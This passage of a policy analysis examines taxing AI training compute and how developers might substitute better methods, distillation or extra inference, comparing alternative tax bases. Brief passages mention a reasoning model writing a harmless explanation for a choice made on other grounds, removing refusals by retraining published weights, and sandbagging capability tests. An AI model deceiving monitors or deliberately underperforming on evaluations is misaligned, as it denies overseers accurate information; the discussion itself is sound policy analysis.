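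The damage from a substitution depends on which developer makes it. The table shows what happens when different developers halve their taxed compute but do as much harm as before.

| Who halves its taxed compute | R² |
|---|---|
| A (harm of 1) | 0.99 |
| B (harm of 2) | 0.90 |
| C (harm of 3) | 0.70 |
| D (harm of 4) | 0.40 |
| All four | 1.00 |

The government can easily correct for an efficiency gain that all developers share. If all four halve their compute, for example, doubling the tax rate restores the ideal tax. The main problem is unequal substitution, especially by the developer with the most dangerous model, because no single rate can then be right for everyone.

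An R² of 0.4 mainly reduces the levy's advantage over a flat charge, and the levy is still useful. If the four developers are equally sensitive to price and their customers do not switch between them, a flat charge of 2.5 per model achieves 83% of the ideal tax's benefit compared with no tax, and the adjusted levy achieves 90% even after D's substitution.

D also has the strongest incentive to substitute. Halving its compute would save D 2 in tax but save A only 0.5, so D can justify spending four times as much to find a method. But substitution may be harder for D. Mertens and colleagues found that better techniques had reduced the compute needed for modest scores far more than they had advanced the frontier. Still, a leading developer can sometimes build a better model with less training compute, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

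A correlation measured before a levy may therefore not hold after it. The 32% and 45% that Mertens and colleagues found describe models whose developers paid no tax on compute, and they concern test scores, not harm. Jacobsen and colleagues assume that no new technology appears, but a levy on compute encourages developers to invent it. A government would have to estimate the relationship again after developers had adjusted to the levy.

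The example also favors compute as a measure of danger by assuming that harm rises in proportion to it. If A, B and C did no harm and D did 10, R² would be only 0.6 before any developer substituted, even though the most dangerous model still used the most compute. A tax that applied only above 3 units could fit this pattern with an R² of 1, but D's developer could then avoid the entire tax by cutting the model's compute from 4 units to 3.

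## Where the risk goes when developers substitute

Two developers can save the same amount of tax but affect safety very differently. One might find a better training method and publish it, letting dozens of companies build what only one could before. The other might keep its old model and run it for longer on a few valuable jobs. We can compare such cases by asking how soon the most capable systems arrive, how many people can build or run them, how easily anyone can watch or stop their use, and how abruptly capability could jump.

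The table compares each shift with a developer's simplest response to a levy, which is training a less capable model and changing nothing else. Its entries are judgements, since nobody has observed developers under such a levy.

| Shift | Arrival of the most capable systems | Who can build or run them | Watching and stopping | Sudden jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Sooner | More can build | Harder, as runs shrink | Possible if methods need large runs |
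| Distillation | Little change | Many more can run | Very hard once weights are public | Sudden spread more than sudden advance |
| More inference | Sooner, on some tasks | Fewer copies at first | Easier for heavy users than for one patient user | Possible, as new techniques work on existing models |

### Leaders and followers

As training gets cheaper, rich and poor developers both benefit. Pilz and colleagues describe this with two functions:

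performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer invests in training compute, f_h turns money into operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement has an access effect (more developers can afford a given level of performance) and a performance effect (each developer gets more performance for the same money). Training a program to recognise pictures with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

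The model has three developers: a frontier company, a smaller company and an individual. The frontier company is the first to reach a dangerous capability, X. By the time the smaller company reaches X, the frontier company has reached a more dangerous capability, Y. Governments should therefore watch the largest developers most closely, but they should also expect X to spread. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between the discovery of a capability and its spread the critical period. Governments and companies can use this time to take precautions, such as repairing software that the new AI model can break into or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

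A levy can shorten this period. If developers share the same methods and their training compute stays constant, its length in years is

critical period = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(g)

where g is the yearly growth factor of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that the leader has ten times as much compute as the follower, that efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, and that X takes 3.5 times the leader's present effective compute.

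| | Leader reaches X | Follower reaches X | Critical period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 12 months | 34 months | 22 months |
| Levy halves both developers' compute | 19 months | 41 months | 22 months |
| Levy halves only the leader's compute | 19 months | 34 months | 15 months |
| The same, and efficiency grows fivefold a year | 15 months | 27 months | 12 months |

A levy on both developers delays everything by about seven months and leaves the critical period the same length. A levy that exempts small runs delays only the leader. The capability still spreads as early as it would have without the levy, so governments have seven months less to prepare after the leader finds it. In the last row, the levy leads developers to find better methods faster, and the follower reaches X more than seven months earlier than it would have with no levy.

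The last row is based on a much stronger research response than the studies of fuel prices suggest. It is also based on the follower learning every new method at once, even though leading companies have become secretive. As Pilz and colleagues point out, OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. But followers would also learn less from a leader that trains smaller models, which would delay them too.

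The example also assumes that capability depends only on effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers some support for this. In two families of open models with different algorithms, the length of tasks a model could complete rose with training compute in much the same way.

The size of the access effect depends on whether new methods work in small runs. In *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Barnett (2026) warns that compute-based controls would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would perform about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, roughly a thirty-thousandth of a 10²⁶-FLOP training run. At the rates Barnett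 cites, efficiency gains would close that gap in two and a half to nine and a half years.

Developers with little compute would take much longer to reach dangerous capabilities if algorithmic progress kept favouring large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that a decade of better algorithms had made training very small models only about 20 times more efficient. If that pattern holds, the performance effect is strong, the access effect is weak, and the leaders stay well ahead. This dependence on scale, which makes a levy hard to offset, therefore also limits how many people can build dangerous models.

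A lead in model capability only sometimes helps the defence. A company with the best model can find and repair software flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. But Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable model for predicting toxicity might not find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. They also describe performance ceilings, where a better model brings little further benefit. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader has no useful advantage left. If a dangerous skill has a similar ceiling, followers eventually match the leader at it.

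### If the levy ends

If a government repealed the tax after several years, developers could return to large training runs with all the methods they had found in the meantime, and capability might jump. People who worry about this use the term "overhang" for the gap between what developers are doing and what they could quickly do.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction on training compute causes rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or fails because developers evade it, and only if progress can catch up with where it would have been. Such rapid progress would be dangerous because researchers would have little time to study each generation of models before the next arrived. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay that recommends limits on research compute, adds that safety work is most productive when models are close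 to a dangerous capability but do not yet have it. A slowdown that ends too early could therefore make developers rush through this period, which it should have prolonged.

A levy creates less of an overhang than a cap, because developers can keep training larger models if they pay. The next table shows how much larger a developer's training runs could become on the day a restriction ended, assuming, as before, that the training compute it can afford grows fourfold a year without any restriction.

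| Restriction | Ends after 2 years | Ends after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% levy at a fixed rate | 2 times | 2 times |
| Levy that rises to keep growth at threefold a year | 1.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Cap at the starting level | 16 times | 1,024 times |

Repealing a 100% levy doubles the training compute a developer can buy with the same money, however long the levy has lasted. By the earlier rule for the Epoch Capabilities Index, that doubling adds about 4.5 points, or four months of recent progress. Repealing a levy that rises every year would add slightly less than that after two years, but about 9 points, or eight months of progress, after five. Lifting a cap after two years would add about 18 points, or more than 15 months of progress.

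The essay also warns that a larger overhang gives developers more reason to evade the rules and makes evasion cheaper. A developer that secretly stopped paying the fixed levy could double its compute, while one that broke a two-year cap could increase it 16-fold.

Better algorithms would add to the jump in capability after repeal only if developers could not use them while the levy was in force. Developers would put a method that works at every scale into their next taxed model, so its benefit would arrive gradually, but they could not use a method that needs a large run until the levy ended. In the extreme formula from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is efficiency and T is training compute. If A is 100 and the levy has held T to 50, a developer's capability is 2,500. If repeal lets T return to 100, capability quadruples to 10,000. If A and the developer's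 budget had both doubled in the meantime, T could rise to 200 and capability to 40,000, 16 times its level under the levy.

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for such jumps in several hundred graphs of technological progress and finds no good example. The closest is the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and then rose rapidly for two years once private car builders could buy the engines. Supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would bring construction costs back to their 1960s level, but they do not expect it to deliver all the savings once projected from the 1960s trend.

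The article suggests three reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. Investors and skilled workers leave an industry that faces a ban. And inputs improve more slowly when a major customer stops buying, which matters for AI because it is one of the main markets for advanced chips, whereas record-breaking cars use hardly any jet engines. These reasons apply more to a ban than to a moderate levy, which would leave most of the investment in place but would also create only a small overhang.

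The sharp fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 may be a recent example, if stored-up research explains it. But no government had held OpenAI back, so the case shows at most that such a catch-up is technically possible.

A lack of practical experience would also limit a jump to larger training runs. According to AI Impacts, a developer learns how to manage a run of 10²⁸ FLOP partly by completing one of 10²⁷. A developer that has trained weaker models has also earned less revenue from them, attracted fewer researchers and sped up its research less.

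Even if capabilities did jump after a slowdown, the earlier delay might be worth it. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that the delay is the direct effect of a slowdown and the rebound only an indirect one. The slowdown would be harmful only if the rebound were so fast that researchers knew less about safety at a given level of capability than they would have without a slowdown. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, takes a similar position in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He supports efforts to restrain AI development but lists overhangs among the ways they could do harm.

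For a levy at a fixed rate, these replies are convincing, because the jump is small and does not grow. They are weaker for a levy that rises every year, especially if the best new methods need large runs. A government could reduce the danger by lowering the rate in steps. If it phased out a 100% levy over a year, training compute would grow eightfold in that year instead of fourfold, but would not double overnight.

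### Small models that anyone can run

Distillation does little to make the most capable systems arrive sooner, because someone still has to train a large teacher model. It could also reduce the number of companies working at the frontier. If five companies would each have trained a large model, but the tax leads four of them to buy outputs from the fifth, a government would have one leading developer to watch instead of five.

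The students, however, can spread widely. At one byte per parameter, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs takes up 32 gigabytes, which fits on a single data-centre chip. The 1.5-billion-parameter version fits on an ordinary laptop. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1,000 gigabytes. He estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and a distilled student needs fewer still.

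Control over a model depends mostly on whether the developer publishes the weights. A company that offers its model only as a service can look for misuse, block customers and add safeguards later. Pilz and colleagues warn that it permanently loses that control if it publishes the weights. Anyone who has them can also train the model further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A government could not undo the release, and according to Barnett, it could not prove to other governments that a developer had deleted an unreleased model. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and nobody has found a reliable way to verify that every copy is gone.

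DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model from 2025 kept 95% of its teacher model's score on familiar competition mathematics but only 69% on graduate-level science. If harmful skills follow the same pattern, narrow ones with plenty of practice material would survive distillation better than those that need broad expert knowledge. Puri's 2026 estimates of the hardware that small models need for phishing and similar frauds are some evidence that distillation could make common crimes cheaper, but they provide little evidence about whether a small model could help someone build a biological weapon.

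Epoch AI estimates that the best large open models trail the best closed models by only about four months. In the example above, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needed 22 months to catch up by itself. People who download a model don't have to train one, so for them the critical period is already much shorter, and distillation could shorten it further.

A student has some safety advantages. It is usually weaker than its teacher, and its developer can filter the teacher's text before training on it. Distillation adds little to the risk that the most powerful systems will escape human control, and it may reduce the number of companies taking that risk. But it is probably the most harmful of the three shifts if the main danger is misuse by many different people.

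### More inference, fewer copies

After training a model, a company can use the same chips to run it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that these chips could run millions of copies at once. Ord argues in his Forethought essay that heavy use of inference on each task would lower this number. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

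The first systems able to do a job as well as a person might then cost more to run than the person's wages. Safety researchers could study them, and political leaders could see them at work, before companies could afford to use them widely. Stolen or published weights would also be worth less, since anyone using them would have to pay for the inference.

A levy would bring only a small part of this benefit. In the earlier example, a 100% levy on training raised inference per task by 41%, so the same chips would run 29% fewer copies. If the company had used half its chips for training and moved the freed chips to inference, it would handle only 9% fewer tasks than before. Ord's 100-fold increase would come from the general development of the technology, which a levy might speed up slightly.

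A limit on the number of copies also doesn't prevent a single dangerous use. Ord expects that someone could spend an enormous amount of inference on a few important tasks. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters usually answers in 1,000 tokens, and someone wants to use 100,000 times as much computation on one question. Answering it would take 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Eight H100 chips running at half the top speed that Bornstein and Bedi list would finish in about ten hours. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $240,000.

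Barnett suggests that if dangerous inference needs a lot of compute, it may be possible only in large clusters that governments already monitor. That is true for someone who wants quick results or thousands of copies working together, but a patient user with one hard problem may need only a few chips. Ord expects inference to be harder to track than training, because companies can spread it across many sites, while a large training run works best in one place. Many current techniques stop helping well before inference compute is increased 100,000-fold, which for now protects against the patient user better than monitoring would.

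These plateaus could also lead to sudden jumps in capability. When researchers find a technique that makes good use of more inference, they can apply it to existing models. Every suitable published model then becomes more capable without a new training run, and therefore without any new tax.

Inference may be easier to oversee than training in one respect, because a person or another program can read a reasoning model's intermediate steps for signs of deception or dangerous plans. A skill learned in training leaves no such text. But the steps help only if they reflect what actually leads the model to its answer, and a model can write a harmless explanation for a choice it made on other grounds. Developers may also hide the steps from outsiders, as Google did with Gemini. The reasoning text is therefore best used as one check among several.

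Developers can also train models to skip the reasoning steps. In the cycle of amplification and distillation that Ord describes, each new model learns to give the amplified model's final answer directly. The new model costs less to use, but it leaves less reasoning for anyone checking it to read. Ord also warns that a company could repeat this cycle privately. The compute would count towards the threshold in the EU's AI Act, but he reads that threshold as requiring oversight only when the company deploys the model. Outsiders might not learn how capable the best systems had become until their release. He therefore thinks it would be very valuable to require companies to disclose their current capabilities.

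### When each side is right

Mowshowitz expects a tax on training runs to favour smaller, less dangerous models. He is right if the danger comes mainly from what a model learns in very large runs, and if small models cannot make up the difference when people use them. Slesinsky, by contrast, had worried about people leaving a model running in a loop without supervision, so he proposed a tax on calls to language models. A tax on training makes such loops relatively cheaper, and they achieve far more now that agents work for hours on software and mathematics.

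He also pointed out that if someone is using a large model, officials can ask whether its developer paid the tax, even if they missed the training run. That is still true, but the check would not reveal much about a distilled student model, whose developer may have paid the small tax on it in full.

Bornstein and Bedi want AI to become more efficient so that academics and small companies can compete and the industry uses less energy. They also see a safety benefit, because a few companies might otherwise control the most powerful systems with nobody able to check them. Their argument is strong if the main danger is concentrated power. But wider access, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, also spreads dangerous capabilities. It is good for safety when a capability helps defenders at least as much as attackers, and bad otherwise.

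The energy argument depends on how developers reduce training compute. A better training method reduces electricity use unless the developer uses the savings for more computation. Replacing training with inference may increase electricity use, as in the earlier example, where total compute rose by 6%. Bornstein and Bedi avoid this problem by charging for the computation used to run models.

Barnett and others expect the danger to shift to models trained with less compute than whatever level a government restricts. This is most plausible for capabilities that are dangerous regardless of what better models can do. If a certain level of skill at designing pathogens is enough to cause a catastrophe, it stays dangerous however far ahead the leading companies move, and each gain in efficiency brings it within reach of more people. A levy can then only delay the danger. For capabilities such as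 hacking, where better models can help defenders stay ahead, a given level of skill becomes less dangerous over time, and the leading companies remain the main concern.

The prediction also requires efficiency to keep improving where the levy does not apply. Barnett concluded in an earlier study that rival states probably already have enough hardware to produce algorithmic innovations, so a levy in one country would not stop this progress. He would go much further than a levy. The international agreement he analyses would prohibit training above a threshold, move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable.

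## Tax bases that leave less room for substitution

A government worried about these shifts could tax something broader than the final training run. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, uses another 10²⁶ FLOP to serve customers and sells $1 billion of tokens. The table shows its tax in millions of dollars, at a hypothetical $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP or 10% of token sales.

| Tax base | No change | Better method | Outside teacher | More inference |
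|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 100 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Fuller count of training | 100 | 50 | 31 | 50 |
| All AI compute | 200 | 150 | 120 | 250 |
| Tokens sold | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 to 200 |

The better method halves the training compute. With an outside teacher, the company trains a student with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The fuller count adds 10²⁴ FLOP for generating the teacher's text and 10²⁵ FLOP for the student's share of the teacher's training. In the last column, the company halves its training compute and doubles its inference compute, and its token tax depends on whether customers pay for the extra tokens.

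A better method saves the company $50 million under every compute-based tax. It doesn't change the token tax, but that tax gives the company no reason to train less.

### Counting everything that goes into a model

The EU has the most detailed rules for counting training compute. Under its AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra safety duties. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines saying that developers should count all compute that updates the weights, and the inference compute that generates private synthetic data. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute used to generate all 100. Developers should also count the compute behind any existing weights that they merge or build on.

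Developers may leave out the training of teacher models and reward models, tests of the finished model, and synthetic data that anyone can access. They may also leave out research that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead to a more efficient training method.

A levy that used this count would tax rollouts and most synthetic data, but not the teacher's training or customers' use of the model. It would also give developers an incentive to publish their synthetic data. Generating 10 trillion tokens with a model of 1 trillion active parameters takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Publishing those tokens would save the developer $20 million in tax, but would also let rivals train on them.

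American state laws have simpler definitions. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). As signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute, as well as models distilled from them. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes distillation under the act as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

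New York removed both the cost test and the distillation clause from its RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). When the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), it will not cover small models distilled from frontier models.

New York also adopted California's definition of a large developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A levy with the same test would exempt a company that spent billions of dollars of investors' money on training but had little revenue.

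### Closing the gaps

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes corrections for four ways of getting more capability from less counted compute. The paper is about thresholds that trigger safety duties, so its corrections would need some changes to work for a tax.

They would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Random variation in a model's loss is about 1%, so they looked for an improvement of 2%, which is large enough to be statistically significant. If loss falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, the increase in compute this takes is

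0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%. This would spare the many people who adapt published models with very little compute. But a small amount of the right training can add a lot of capability. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, only just above the 15% line. The EU's line for outsiders is higher still. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An outside company could have done what DeepSeek did without crossing it.

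Pistillo and Villalobos offer two options for distilled models. The rules could cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Or the threshold could be ten times lower for students, because distillation can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. Under a tax, the second option would mean a rate ten times higher for students. That is too high if Epoch AI is right that distillation rarely saves that much compute across a broad set of capabilities, and it would apply even if the teacher's owner had already paid tax on the teacher.

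Their third correction covers model expansion, in which a developer uses a trained model's weights as part of a larger new model. Because this saved 20% to 76% of the training compute in experiments, they suggest lowering a 10²⁶ threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10²⁵, or to 2 × 10²⁵ to be cautious.

The last correction converts unusually heavy inference into training compute. The paper estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference per request is worth about 100 times more training. In its example, someone runs a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at 10¹⁵ FLOP per request instead of the normal 10¹¹, so the model counts as if it had been trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. (The paper describes the increase in inference as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.) Under a levy, one customer's heavy use would raise the developer's tax from $1 million to $100 million. Developers would probably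 respond by limiting how long customers could run their models, but nobody could enforce such a limit on a model with published weights.

### Sharing out a teacher's compute

Adding a teacher's compute to its students' totals can tax the same FLOP many times. The earlier company, with one large teacher and ten students, owed $110 million when the levy taxed every run once. If the government taxed the teacher and then added its full training compute to every student's total, the company would owe $1.11 billion. Double counting is harmless when the total only decides which safety rules apply, but a levy has to avoid it. One way is to divide the teacher's compute:

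student's taxed compute = its own training + generating its data + s × teacher's training

Here s is the student's share of the teacher, and the shares add up to 1. If ten students have equal shares and we ignore data generation, each owes $11 million. The total is again $110 million, with no separate tax on the teacher.

When the first student is ready, however, nobody knows how many more will follow. Taxing the teacher's training when it happens, and students only on their own compute, is simpler. Value-added tax is similar in that a shop deducts the tax its suppliers have already paid. The government then needs to work out shares only for untaxed teachers, such as foreign ones. If a foreign teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and produces 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime, a student that trains on 100 billion of them has a 1% share, for which its developer owes $1 million.

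This calculation requires the foreign company to disclose its training compute and total output. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the EU's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone could trace such contributions reliably. They give the example of UltraFeedback, a public dataset built from the outputs of 17 models, many from companies that have not disclosed their compute.

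They would instead count only the inference that an already trained teacher model performs for a particular student model. Calculating the teacher's probabilities would count, but generating text that other developers could reuse would not, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation as part of training compute. A tax that followed this rule would push developers towards training students on generated text rather than on the teacher's probabilities.

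The rules for combined models also differ. If a developer builds one model out of ten that each took 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Commission's guidelines count the total, 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, because combining models adds less capability than the total suggests. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. A levy on every run as it happened would need neither rule.

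### Why a sharp threshold attracts runs just below it

Suppose each doubling of training compute is worth $200 million to a developer, and 10²⁶ FLOP cost $70 million before tax. The table shows the most profitable run size under three versions of the one-dollar levy.

| What the developer pays tax on | Most profitable run (FLOP) | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | $0 |
| Every FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | $170 million |
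| Only the FLOP above 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | $70 million |
| The whole run, if it exceeds 10²⁶ | Just below 10²⁶ | $0 |

In the last row, exceeding the threshold by one FLOP costs the developer $100 million. Even its best run above the threshold would leave it $66 million worse off than stopping just below, so it stops just below, as do other developers with similar plans.

The threshold produces the smallest run in the table, but it gives this developer the strongest reason to find substitutes. Just below the line, extra capability equivalent to a 1% larger run is worth $2.9 million. Under a tax on every FLOP, it is worth only $1.7 million, because the developer has already bought all the compute worth buying at the taxed price. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, warned that the EU's threshold "incentivizes providers to optimize models to fall under the threshold"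 without necessarily making them less dangerous.

A tax on every FLOP still rewards substitution, but one more FLOP never causes a jump in the total tax owed. If the government wants to spare small developers, taxing only the compute above a threshold is a reasonable compromise. Some developers would still limit their runs to the threshold, because each additional 10¹⁸ FLOP costs $1.70 above it instead of $0.70, but far fewer would do so than if crossing it made the whole run taxable.

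A tax also requires more accurate counting than a threshold does. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so a developer could report 23% less than it had used and stay within the margin. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that would save it $23 million in tax.

### Taxing all AI compute

If a government taxed all AI computation at the same rate, developers could no longer save tax by moving work from training to inference. The tax would also cover computation used for experiments, rollouts, synthetic data and teacher models, without anyone having to classify it by purpose.

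In the earlier example of trading training for inference, a 100% tax on training alone raised the cost of a given capability by 41% and the total computation by 6%. A 41% tax on both training and inference would raise the cost by the same amount, so developers would have an equally strong reason to accept less capability. Those that kept their target would use no more computation than before the tax.

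Developers could still reduce the tax they owe by using better training methods or moving the work abroad. The main new distortion is that the tax would fall on harmless use, which Albrecht objected to. The government would also have to decide what counts as AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind search results would count, since those results indirectly produce data for training AI models.

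Taxing electricity would make measurement easier, because utilities already meter it. Bornstein and Bedi describe a 2024 proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin for a tax of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour on data centres. They object that it would penalise data centres that run on clean energy and encourage companies to relocate. The tax would also be small compared with the levies discussed here. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and draws 1 kilowatt including cooling, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 69 million kilowatt-hours, and the tax would be $3.6 million. More energy-efficient chips would reduce the tax further without making the model less capable.

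A tax on chips would be a single payment, which Ramzanali proposes collecting from data-centre operators or from chip importers and exporters. It would encourage owners to use more of their chips' capacity. Erben and colleagues report that training language models typically uses 20% to 60% of a chip's top speed, which is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for an H100. A $30,000 tax on a chip that ran at 30% of that speed for four years would come to $0.79 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 60%, it would come to $0.40. Training with 8-bit numbers would also lower the tax per operation, whereas the EU's counting rules treat every operation equally, whatever its precision. Chips bought before the tax took effect would not be taxed.

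### Taxing tokens sold

A token tax applies to the use of AI models, so a developer that replaced training with inference would pay more tax if it charged customers for the extra tokens. Moving data centres abroad would not help the developer avoid the tax, because Irwin and colleagues propose collecting it where customers use the tokens.

However, tokens are a poor unit of measurement. The same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another, and each company's software divides text differently. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose separate rates for different families of models. They also suggest charging a percentage of the price, which solves part of the problem because a provider that fits more text into each token can charge more per token. But providers would owe no tax on free chatbots.

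The cloud company that audits the provider would first check the provider's token count from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the provider's systems. A company that runs its models in its own data centres would have the same duties, so it would audit itself. Irwin and colleagues list models that customers run on their own machines as an unsolved problem.

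For safety, the larger gap is that the tax does not cover work that companies do not sell. A developer could use its best model for its own research, or to teach the next model, without owing tax. An outside developer that bought tokens to train a student model would not pay, because the tax exempts purchases by businesses. Even without the exemption, the tax on $1 million of tokens would be only $100,000. A token tax can raise revenue and discourage some wasteful use, but it gives developers almost no reason to train less dangerous models and may even encourage them to keep their best models for themselves.

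### Tradable permits

With permits, the government chooses a quantity of compute and lets the market set the price. If it issues permits for 100 units of training compute, two developers might start with 50 each. Suppose one finds a method that halves its needs and sells its 25 spare permits to the other. The second developer can now train with 75 units, and the total is still 100. Under a tax, the second developer would have no new reason to buy more compute, and the total would fall to 75.

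When the number of permits is fixed, efficiency gains increase capability instead of reducing compute use. If efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, so does the effective compute that the permits allow. To hold effective compute steady, the government would have to withdraw 71% of the remaining permits every year.

A limit on total compute also does not limit the largest training run. One company could buy most of the permits, or save them for several years and use them all at once. Bornstein and Bedi would allow both trading and saving, which suits their aims of saving energy and helping small companies, but their scheme covers only inference. Allowing this for training could produce the sudden jump in capability that a levy's supporters want to avoid.

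Their scheme does not actually fix a quantity of FLOP. Each company receives free permits for electrical power according to

permits = FLOP the company uses × benchmark power per FLOP × adjustment factor

The adjustment factor is normally 1. The number of FLOP a company may perform is its permits divided by its power use per FLOP. A company at the benchmark can therefore perform as many FLOP as it already does, however many that is. A company that needs half as much power per FLOP can perform twice as many, or keep its current number and sell half its permits.

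This rewards better chips and cooling, but it rewards better algorithms much less. A developer that halves the FLOP it uses per answer has spare permits at first. If officials then base its allocation on recent use, as the EU does for carbon permits with a two-year average, the developer soon receives half as many. Bornstein and Bedi chose free permits that grow with output because they feared companies would otherwise move abroad. A stricter cap would avoid weakening the reward for better algorithms, but it would give companies more reason to leave.

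### Charging for capability

A levy could instead rise with a model's measured capability. In principle, this would address all three shifts, because developers would owe the same amount for equally capable models regardless of how they built them. Distilled models would no longer get a discount, and testers could allow each model plenty of inference compute.

The obvious danger of basing a tax on test results is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Erben and colleagues warn that developers can train a model to do badly on particular tests, or submit a different model from the one they deploy. Even when developers are honest, results vary with the wording of the questions. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the tax would also come too late to affect the decision to start a training run.

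Commercial pressure would limit sandbagging on skills that customers pay for, since a company could not easily advertise a model as excellent at programming while telling the tax office that it is poor. That pressure would not apply to a model's knowledge of pathogens, or to internal models, which have no customers. A capability tax would therefore work better for ordinary skills than for the ones that matter most to safety.

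The EU already uses tests alongside compute to decide which models pose a systemic risk. Officials can classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if it is capable enough, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer and does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption. Tests work better here than in a tax schedule based on scores, because officials can ask for more evidence when a result looks suspicious.

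Erben and colleagues also suggest using tests to look for models that perform too well for their reported compute. This could expose a developer that hid a large run. But a levy encourages developers to get more from each FLOP, so honest developers would increasingly look suspicious too.

A government could also keep compute as the base and raise the rate as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, a rate that starts at one dollar would have to reach $12.25 after two years to keep the tax on a given capability constant. Epoch AI's range for annual efficiency growth, from 2-fold to 50-fold, implies a rate between $4 and $2,500 after two years. Raising the rate to match progress that developers share would not correct for methods that a single developer keeps to itself.

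Erben and colleagues considered a threshold that would stay at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, but warned that leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose. They prefer regular expert reviews. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the EU threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware. California legislators considered letting the state attorney general adjust the definitions in SB 53 but removed that provision, according to an analysis for an Assembly committee.

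Bornstein and Bedi mention a different arrangement, in which a developer pays a deposit and gets it back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. The charge depends on harm, so a developer could not reduce it by substituting away from training compute. This might work for frequent, limited harms, but no deposit a company could afford would be large enough for a catastrophe.

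### What an international collector would measure

Some of these taxes would work much better if many countries collected them together, because developers can move computation abroad. The table shows what a joint collector would need to know.

| Tax base | What it would have to measure | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP in every run, the purpose of each job and the origin of its data | Undeclared runs and undisclosed teachers |
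| All AI compute | The number, speed and running time of AI chips | Unregistered chips |
| Tokens sold | Sales by country and type of customer | Free, internal and self-hosted use |
| Permits | The computation covered, plus who owns each permit | Runs without permits |
| Capability | Test results for every model, including unreleased ones | Hidden skills |

Chip records are enough for a rough count of FLOP:

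FLOP = number of chips × top speed × running time × share of top speed achieved

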